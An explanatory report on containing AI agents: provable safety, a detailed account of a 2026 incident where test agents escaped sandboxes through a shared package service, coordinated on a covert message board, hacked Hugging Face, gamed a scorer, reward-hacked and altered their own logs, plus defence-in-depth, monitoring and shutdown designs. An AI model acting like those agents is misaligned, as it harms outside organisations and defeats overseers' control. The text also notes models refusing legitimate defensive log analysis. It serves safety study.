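The position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that a system kept fixed can become unsafe as the world around it changes. That is a good reason to update systems, but an update that improves performance may still make a system less safe, so *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends renewing the safety case after each change.

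Moon and Varshney's proof is unusual because it still holds after the model learns, even if the model changes completely. This is because it covers any request the model could make. The operator has to repeat the proof only if the framework or the list of permitted actions changes.

### Systems that carry their own proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed hardware would run only programs that come with a safety proof, so the burden of proof falls on whoever supplies the program. Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, an idea from a 1998 thesis by the computer scientist George Necula, and divide the work into four parts:

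1. An AI system learns how to do a task.
2. People, with help from AI, specify exactly what the finished program must and must not do.
3. AI writes an ordinary program that does the task and meets the specification.
4. AI finds a proof that it does.

The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A search for a proof may have to consider an enormous number of candidates, but a checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker of only about 300 lines that handles general mathematics. People would need to trust the checker, the specification and the hardware, but not the AI that wrote the program and the proof.

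The halting problem doesn't prevent this, because the hardware runs only programs that come with a valid proof. Melo and colleagues say their own result strengthens the case for building systems from proven parts.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call their approach the only path to controllable AI with general, human-like abilities. They argue that if a safety property has no proof on a finite computer, it can fail in some way that a capable AI might find. But a proof can exist and still be far too long to find or store. Failing to find one is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

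Turning what a neural network has learned into an ordinary program may be harder than finding the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the systems people finally run would generally not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify easily. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this conversion as a research goal but expects it to work only for some abilities. For example, a physicist can typically write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that reproduces how they recognise their own mother.

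### The difficulty of specifying harm

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so proving that a program is safe requires someone to write down what counts as harm. The impossibility proof avoids this problem by including a command whose only purpose is to harm people. Real programs have no such command. The same instruction can send a birthday greeting or a blackmail threat, and whether a message is a threat depends on its words, the recipient and the recipient's history with the sender.

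Tegmark and Omohundro reply that work can start with requirements that are easy to state, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer. Critics doubt this approach will work for subtler dangers. In the comments under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of similar proposals, one reader asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Another thought most of the research programme was too immature to help soon, but saw value in using AI to make software more secure.

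*AI Security Priorities* (2026) says AI coding agents could make formal verification affordable for much more of the software that AI systems run on, including the controls that determine which files a process can read. But it accepts that verification cannot remove every risk.

Even a narrow specification can go wrong without anyone noticing. Moon and Varshney tried their method on an agent that looks up documents, using a template written for a different kind of agent. In one version of the test, the AI left a field in the template empty because nothing in the new agent matched it. The safety rule about that field was then true only because it had nothing to apply to, just as "everyone in the room is wearing a hat" is true of an empty room. The proof was valid and passed every automatic check, even though that rule provided no protection.

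## The 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment

OpenAI relied on sandboxes, network rules and monitoring to confine agents to its test environment, but it had no proof that these safeguards would work. In July 2026, agents it was testing reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until nine days after the break-in began.

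### A test with the usual safeguards turned down

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, that proves it succeeded. Developers run such tests before they release a model to find out what it could do if misused and what safeguards it needs.

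OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left out the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests in its products. OpenAI's first statement on the incident (2026) says the models were also less inclined than usual to refuse such work. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model of similar size, which drove most of the attack. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, by Jackson and Ford (2026), says 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased model.

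OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the sandboxes as "isolated virtual computers in the cloud". The technical report calls them containers, a lighter form of isolation than virtual machines, and mentions a virtual machine around them. The agents had no direct internet connection, and OpenAI meant most of them to work alone. But they could install software from a package service on OpenAI's own network, which could reach the internet to fetch packages. Many sandboxes shared this service and a single set of credentials.

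### Warnings from May to early July

The trouble began in training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent kept looking for a solution. It tried and failed to get online through the package service, but left a file there. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the service asking whether anyone had it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to write their own.

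OpenAI calls the result a message board. The agents created it using credentials OpenAI had given them, without needing to exploit a flaw. By 26 May they had also found a way onto the internet through the service, this time by exploiting a flaw. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response did not know what the board meant.

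In late June, agents gained administrator access to the package service. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The run continued for another week, until the volume of agent activity brought the service down on 4 July.

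On 5 July, responders found evidence of an administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, and over the next day closed the routes they knew about. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board, although that wasn't the purpose. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

By the evening of 8 July, agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet. According to the technical report, the research model behind them had been in training while the earlier board and internet access existed. If the model learned the idea then, which the timing does not prove, wiping the service's storage would not have removed it.

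### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their containers. When one of them tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the package service was still a way round those controls.

Several agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. On 10 July, one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and shared them on the message board. The next day, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's production servers, which run its public service. The agents spread to other groups of machines over the weekend, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

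Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion partly with AI and wanted to use AI to analyse the records too. The commercial models it tried first refused, because the records were full of real attack commands and the providers' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The refusals delayed the investigation, and Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The attacking agents had been running without these safety filters.

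On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Forlini (2026) calls what followed a "stunning turn of events" in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials in its research systems, and agents gained administrator control of one of the company's own clusters the same day. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

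*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* takes its count of the secrets read at OpenAI from the technical report. Those secrets included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

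| What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that used the main message board, 8–13 July | About 1,200 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Messages and files they exchanged there | More than 70,000 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Hugging Face production servers on which agents ran code | 41 | OpenAI's technical report |
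| Attacker's actions in Hugging Face's records | More than 17,000 | Hugging Face |
| Stored secrets that agents read at OpenAI | 956 | Axios |

Agents posted seventy thousand messages on the board in about five days, or roughly nine a minute, day and night, which is more than a person could follow. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share of them ever used the board. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

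The damage was smaller than one might expect from these figures. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data, but Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

### What training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of the training runs that had contributed to the research model. In one run, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that had nothing to do with the task, especially when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken. Some of these attempts earned a reward.

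In one case of reward hacking, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface offered no way to set one. The agent took far more control of its environment than the task called for, changed the time and succeeded.

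OpenAI says only that this reinforcement may have contributed to what happened in July. The increase during training fits that explanation. Confirming it would require comparing the model with one that had the same training without those rewards.

The message board may also have come from training. OpenAI teaches its models to work in teams using an official tool for exchanging information, and believes this training led them to keep exchanging information in settings where the tool was switched off. In the training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

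### Tasks the agents would not abandon

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. ExploitGym's developers had warned that some tasks might be impossible, because it isn't always clear whether a weakness in a program can be used to break into it. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products allow, and the agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to end up on the board. A lower limit would probably have ended many of these runs before the agents left their sandboxes, but it would also have hidden some of what the models could do, and OpenAI wanted to know the most they could do.

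According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They therefore had little need to steal the answers, which early reports had given as the motive for the attack.

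*Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on preventing AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions, compares the accounts and treats the motive as contested. Hugging Face's investigators concluded that an agent was looking for the test's solutions. OpenAI's August report, which is closer to the METR and Redwood finding, says most of the agents already had the right flag but thought the scorer would require more.

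OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained a flag, so those agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed. Attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores. This behaviour is harder to prevent than ordinary reward hacking, in which an engineer can look for the loophole that raises the score and close it, because the agents were acting on a mistaken belief about what would earn a reward.

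Agents also influenced one another. OpenAI describes one that recognised an action against Hugging Face as unauthorised and paused, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Other agents read the board and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Agents running on the same model could therefore behave in opposite ways, and someone who checked a few runs might have seen only refusals.

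For the outside investigation, three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read about 1,300 very long records. They had no access to the research model. OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first messages in May and most of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Jackson and Ford object that the company under investigation chose both the investigators and what they saw. Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's openness and stand by their conclusions. They also found that some agents had altered parts of the record of their own actions. All the alterations they noticed were small tests, but they could not rule out having missed others.

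### One service behind many sandboxes

OpenAI's sandboxes separated the agents from one another, but the package service connected them again. Days after the disclosure, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that an environment with access to such a service was never truly sealed off (quoted in Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Lampson's rule was meant to close this kind of gap.

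Besides providing an escape route, a shared service makes escape more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 10,000 finds a way out by itself. About two of 20,000 isolated agents would escape, and each discovery would be lost when that agent's run ended. If the agents could leave notes for one another, all 20,000 could use both discoveries, including agents that started days later.

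Notes and files can also outlast the agents that made them. On 19 July, a different internal model in a separate test came across material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to create new administrator credentials. Stopping every agent in the first attack would not have prevented this, because the material was in storage.

Fixing the flaws in the service's software would have closed the routes to the internet, but it would not have prevented the first message board, because the service was never designed to keep its users' activity separate. To prevent that, OpenAI would have had to give each agent its own copy of the service, remove the agents' ability to leave anything there, or do without the service.

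Telling agents not to use a connection is a weaker measure than removing it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, recreated 96 reported incidents involving AI agents, each in two versions that were identical except that one lacked the hazard reported as the cause. One such hazard was a test database that was also the live one. Agents built on five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard present, and in at most 1% with it removed. Most of the harm still occurred when a rule was repeated to the agents, but a warning that named the hazard and its consequence helped considerably. Most of these incidents were much simpler than the one at OpenAI, and few involved deliberate efforts to get round a restriction. If rules often fail with agents that overlook a hazard, they are unlikely to work better with agents that are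 trying to escape.

### The people who could have stopped the runs

By 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had done the hard parts of a shutdown. Its tools had detected the activity, and its staff had traced it to a particular test. The company owned the machines and could have ended the run without asking anybody, but it did not decide to do so. A faster kill switch would therefore have made no difference.

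The decision looks worse now than it probably did then. The run was a hacking test, so the staff expected to see hacking, and there was no known victim outside the company. They also did not have the report that another team had observed internet access a month before. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

Staff went further in their response on 5 July but treated the incident as a software break-in. They repaired the software and restarted the tests with the same kind of agents and the same impossible tasks. The agents then found other weaknesses in the rebuilt service.

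OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they did not do on 27 June.

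Other safeguards from OpenAI's products might have prevented much of the behaviour. In OpenAI's own experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when the company added the instructions and surrounding software that its products use. These preliminary results suggest that customers faced a much smaller risk than OpenAI's researchers did. But a test of what a model can do at its worst has to leave out some of those safeguards, so the sandbox and the people watching it have to make up for them.

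### Stopping the runs and locking away the weights

Once OpenAI understood the cause, it could act quickly. On 19 and 20 July it stopped the active ExploitGym runs, blocked the test from starting again and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models and locked the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI ended all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. It moved the saved versions of the weights into restricted storage and deleted the available copies from their original locations.

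All of this was possible because one company owned the machines and held the weights. Even with full access to its own systems, OpenAI overlooked another saved version from the same family that was still in light use. It found and shut down that version on 29 July, six days after the family was supposedly offline.

An event during the attack also suggests that an earlier stop would have worked. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of every agent that Wijk and colleagues had identified as a central coordinator. The investigators don't know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, although they think this was partly because the agents lacked useful results. The remaining agents did not replace the lost coordinators well enough to sustain the attack at its former scale.

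Stopping the agents did not repair the damage they had done, so Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and OpenAI had to rebuild an entire cluster. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion into its own systems by closing its side of the connection, a week before OpenAI knew about it. It did this without controlling the model or knowing who was running it.

### Other test escapes in 2026

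OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, a Claude model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

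These models did not have to break out because they already had an open internet connection, although the instructions said there was none. The same had happened in OpenAI's test with the outside company Irregular. Anthropic attributes the open connection in its own tests to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. When the evidence suggested otherwise, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, while a newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into these three cases, which were not a controlled comparison. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records.

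Meta made a similar disclosure on 5 August. In a letter to the company, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) names the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questions whether Meta's containment and monitoring were adequate. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's explanation that a mistake by Irregular gave the model internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. Irregular said this was the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed and did not involve a "sandbox escape", according to Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*. Checking the connection before the test would have caught the mistake at Anthropic and Meta, but not the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service.

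Nobody knows how common such escapes are. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening there "for a while". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers left a test environment, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions. That total includes other misbehaviour as well as escapes. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay contained. The public record also depends on what companies choose to reveal. Booth notes that the laws in California and New York require a report only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the break-in at Hugging Face fell far below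 both thresholds.

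## Combining safeguards so that one failure does not defeat them all

Safety engineers assume that any single safeguard will eventually fail, so they install several, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. They call this defence in depth. A nuclear reactor, for example, has sealed fuel rods inside a steel vessel inside a concrete building. Similarly, a developer can run an agent in a virtual machine, restrict its network connection, monitor what it does and keep a kill switch ready.

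### Why the safeguards have to be independent

Suppose an agent can do harm only by getting past three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

If there is also a 2% chance of a common-cause failure, one event that disables all three safeguards at once, the chance that nothing stops the agent becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098, or about 2.1%. That is about 21 times as high as before, and the common cause accounts for about 95% of the new total.

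| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a 2% common cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

Adding a fourth safeguard makes almost no difference, but halving the chance of the common cause lowers the total to 1.1%. An operator who already has three safeguards therefore gains more by finding out what they share than by adding another.

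The reactors at Fukushima in Japan had both grid power and backup generators to run their cooling systems. In March 2011, an earthquake cut the grid power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the generators.

Cloud-based AI systems have their own common causes of failure. If many sandboxes use the same service, a flaw in that service can connect them all, as in the 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment. If one set of credentials controls the virtual machines, the activity records and the kill switch, an agent that obtains those credentials can interfere with all three. If every alarm comes from one monitoring system, an incident it misses will not trigger any safeguard that depends on an alarm.

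An agent's skill can cause several safeguards to fail together, even if they share no parts. Suppose one agent in ten is so capable that each safeguard fails against it half the time, while each fails against the other agents about 5.6% of the time. Each safeguard's average failure rate is still about one in ten, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. But the chance that all three fail is about 1.3%, rather than the 0.1% expected if failures were independent, because an agent that has got past one safeguard is more likely to be a skilled one.

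In its technical report on the escape, OpenAI recommends overlapping and independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack. It adds that the controls also need protection because models may attack them.

### Guillotine, a design with several layers

*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes a system of the same name that applies defence in depth to the machines running a single model. The system is designed to contain a model that studies its surroundings to find a way out.

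The innermost layer is the hardware. On an ordinary processor, the hypervisor shares hardware with the programs it confines, and information can leak between them through the shared parts. Guillotine would give the model its own processor cores and memory, with no wiring to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores could pause the model's cores, read and change their memory, or cut their power, but the model's cores could do none of this to the hypervisor's. The hardware would also prevent the model from adding new code to itself while running.

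The hardware does much of the separating, so the hypervisor software can be simpler than usual. Every request to a network, storage device or graphics chip would go through the hypervisor, which could record them all. Mickens and colleagues want developers to prove mathematically that this software is correct. If the hypervisor failed one of its own checks, the system would go offline.

Guillotine would identify itself whenever it connected to another computer, to warn that a dangerous model might be involved. It would refuse connections from other Guillotine systems so that models could not work together to improve one another. This rule covers only direct connections, so two models could still leave messages in an outside service that both can use, as OpenAI's agents did, unless the hypervisor blocked that service too.

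The outermost layer is physical. Guillotine has six levels of isolation, and the last three use kill switches that act on cables, power or the building.

| Level | What happens | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model works under the normal restrictions | Not applicable |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or records more | Yes |
| Severed | The model has no inputs or outputs, but its machines stay on for inspection | Yes |
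| Offline | The machines lose power, and their cables disconnect | Yes |
| Decapitation | The kill switch damages the cables | Only by replacing the cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or another method destroys the machines and the systems that support them | No |

Seven administrators would control the level. Any three could tighten it, but five would have to agree to relax it. A model would have to win over at least five to loosen its restrictions or to stop the others from tightening them. If each administrator independently had a 10% chance of giving in, the chance of five or more doing so would be about 1 in 5,700. Independence is doubtful here too, because all seven might read the same persuasive argument.

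The hypervisor and the administrators' console would also exchange a regular signal, and the system would go offline if either side stopped receiving it.

Guillotine is still a design. Mickens and colleagues describe no prototype and report no tests, so it is unclear how well the system would contain a model or how much it would slow the model down. Several of its parts already exist. Researchers have built small hypervisors and proved them free of some common types of error, and companies sell security hardware that requires several people to approve an action. Hertogh, in a thesis at Leiden University, had already worked on keeping a virtual machine and its host on separate processor cores.

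Even a working Guillotine would depend on a separate program to detect misbehaviour. Mickens and colleagues list methods this program could use but do not otherwise specify it. If the program raised no alarm and the administrators noticed nothing, the model would stay at the standard isolation level.

Guillotine would make models more expensive to run, so Mickens and colleagues want laws that require it for the most dangerous ones, backed by in-person inspections. They suggest that compliant companies could face less legal liability if something still went wrong.

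### What governments would have to build in advance

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists three capacities authorities would need to stop dangerous AI work across many sites: restricting the training of new models, the use of finished ones, and the further training that can add abilities to a finished model. If someone has already trained a dangerous model, limits on new training come too late, and the authorities have to control where it runs.

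These capacities depend on preparations in six areas. Authorities would need to know where AI chips are, control the factories that make them, monitor how data centres use them, monitor developers, keep weights and research secrets from spreading, and oversee research. In the researchers' preliminary ratings from July 2025, monitoring or restricting chips at the data centre faced no technological obstacle, securing model weights still needed significant work, and chips that report their own location or enforce rules on their own use had no working prototypes.

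For emergencies, the researchers also propose ways to trace which machines a system is using. They suggest identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms to make it harder for a system to acquire resources. They also want circuit breakers in stock markets, power grids and supply chains so that a failure in one part does not spread.

Circuit breakers are especially useful because they can work independently of the other measures. A stock exchange can halt trading after a sudden fall in prices without knowing that an AI system caused it. Many of the other measures, by contrast, depend on a complete record of where the chips are, so a data centre missing from the record could escape inspection, monitoring and shutdown.

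The researchers compared five plans for a halt and found that most rely on some measures with the lowest level of readiness. They conclude that the infrastructure has to exist before anyone needs it, and that chips will become harder to track the longer governments wait. They acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand international government authority over AI development.

### What OpenAI changed after the escape

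On 26 August 2026, OpenAI announced changes to its research systems, some complete and others still under way. High-risk code from models must now run in a virtual machine. One set of network controls protects the sandbox and a separate set protects the whole cluster, so an agent that defeats the first still faces the second. High-risk work may no longer reach the internet indirectly through another service, except one that supplies stored web content. If these controls work as described, they close the kind of route the agents used in July.

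OpenAI also requires that written reasoning be monitored whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It is expanding automatic grading that rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, because impossible tasks led to much of the activity in July.

These measures are expensive and can delay training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI also paused some training of its most advanced models. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. A developer that fears falling behind its competitors has a reason to scale back such measures once public attention fades.

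In August, OpenAI was still developing a tool to find and halt tests across the company. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a working system of the same name. The system tracks every research job that uses a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop.

Control Room stops a job by withholding permission. When a monitor or a person orders a stop, Control Room marks the job, and the software that runs the model refuses the job's next request. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to the software temporarily storing earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service is restored. According to 凤凰网, this default refusal covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models,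 and the company is extending it to other research.

If 100 copies of an agent each took one action every 10 seconds, they would take about 350 actions in 35 seconds and 18,000 in the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its staff to assess a severe alert.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) described four automatic layers of monitoring that come before a human response: detectors that read a model's internal activity, a second model that reviews its behaviour, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

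Adding layers of monitoring can catch more incidents or fewer, depending on how the layers are connected. If each of four layers checks only what the previous one flagged, and each catches 90% of the real incidents it checks, the chain catches about 66%. If all four checked everything independently, and any one could raise the alarm, they would miss one incident in 10,000. They would also raise many more false alarms, which is a reason to use a chain.

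OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, extends defence in depth to every stage of a model's development and use. It combines sandboxes during research with alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the model, and adds protection against misuse once customers can use it.

The evidence that OpenAI made these changes comes mostly from OpenAI. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that METR found several gaps in the monitoring as it stood in July, and that OpenAI says it has fixed them but METR has not checked.

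### Safeguards that wait for an alarm

Power cuts, kill switches and stricter levels of isolation all depend on somebody noticing a problem. Expiring credentials do too, because an operator needs a reason to stop renewing them. A virtual machine can contain an agent without anyone noticing a problem, but if the agent gets out, the next safeguard usually depends on someone noticing. Only permanent isolation avoids this dependence, but it removes most of what makes the system useful.

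A failure of detection can therefore defeat nearly every other safeguard at once. Suppose an operator has three ways to stop an agent, each of which independently fails one time in ten, but all three wait for a monitor that misses 20% of incidents. The chance that an incident continues is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001, or about 20%. Adding a fourth way to stop the agent would barely change that figure, but adding a second, independent monitor that also misses 20% of incidents would lower it to about 4%.

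Detection also affects how long several safeguards can delay an agent. Suppose each of three safeguards stops nine attempts in ten. If staff notice every breach and repair it, the agent has to get past all three in a single attempt, which takes 1,000 attempts on average. If nobody notices, the agent can keep its progress and work on one safeguard at a time, which takes about 30 attempts.

Two monitors are independent only if they use different evidence. If both read a model's written reasoning, anything the model leaves out could mislead both. Network records and reports from outsiders do not depend on what the model writes. For example, Hugging Face noticed the July attack on its systems before OpenAI did.

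A monitor that performs well on one model may perform worse on the next, so developers need to test it again each time.

A company can detect some problems without judging a model's behaviour. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. If a company keeps a complete list of the copies that should be running, any running copy that isn't on it is a reason to investigate, however harmless it looks.

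### What an outsider could check

A regulator, auditor or large customer could ask a company for evidence on four points.

| What to check | A practical test | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An inventory of copies | Pick machines at random and compare what they are running with the list | OpenAI says Control Room tracks its research jobs; in July, before it had the system, it overlooked a saved model for six days |
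| A named person with authority to stop | Ask who is on duty tonight and whether they need anyone's approval | OpenAI says on-call staff can end experiments, but its August report assigns responsibility to teams |
| Rehearsed shutdowns with measured times | Start a harmless practice incident without warning, and time it until the last copy stops | OpenAI gives a maximum of 35 seconds, counted from the decision to stop |
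| A stop path the system cannot reach | List every account, service and machine that both the agent and the stop path use | Guillotine's separate hardware is only a design; OpenAI says Control Room refuses requests if someone tampers with it |

The inventory is the easiest to test with statistics. If 1% of a company's machines were running something missing from the list, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The inspector would have to choose from all the company's machines, including any the company failed to mention. Records of chip sales could help show whether it had left any out.

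The evidence is weakest for rehearsals, because OpenAI's 35-second figure covers only one step of a response. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert. A useful rehearsal would measure the whole time from the first alert to the start of the shutdown, and would include a night or a weekend.

Outsiders can also read what companies disclose about their models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The framework is voluntary, so outsiders cannot tell from the reports how much OpenAI left out.

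Safeguards need to be checked repeatedly because companies constantly change their systems. OpenAI warns in its technical report that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a security gap by accident. An inspector may confirm in March that agents cannot reach the stop path, then find in April that a routine update has given them access to it.
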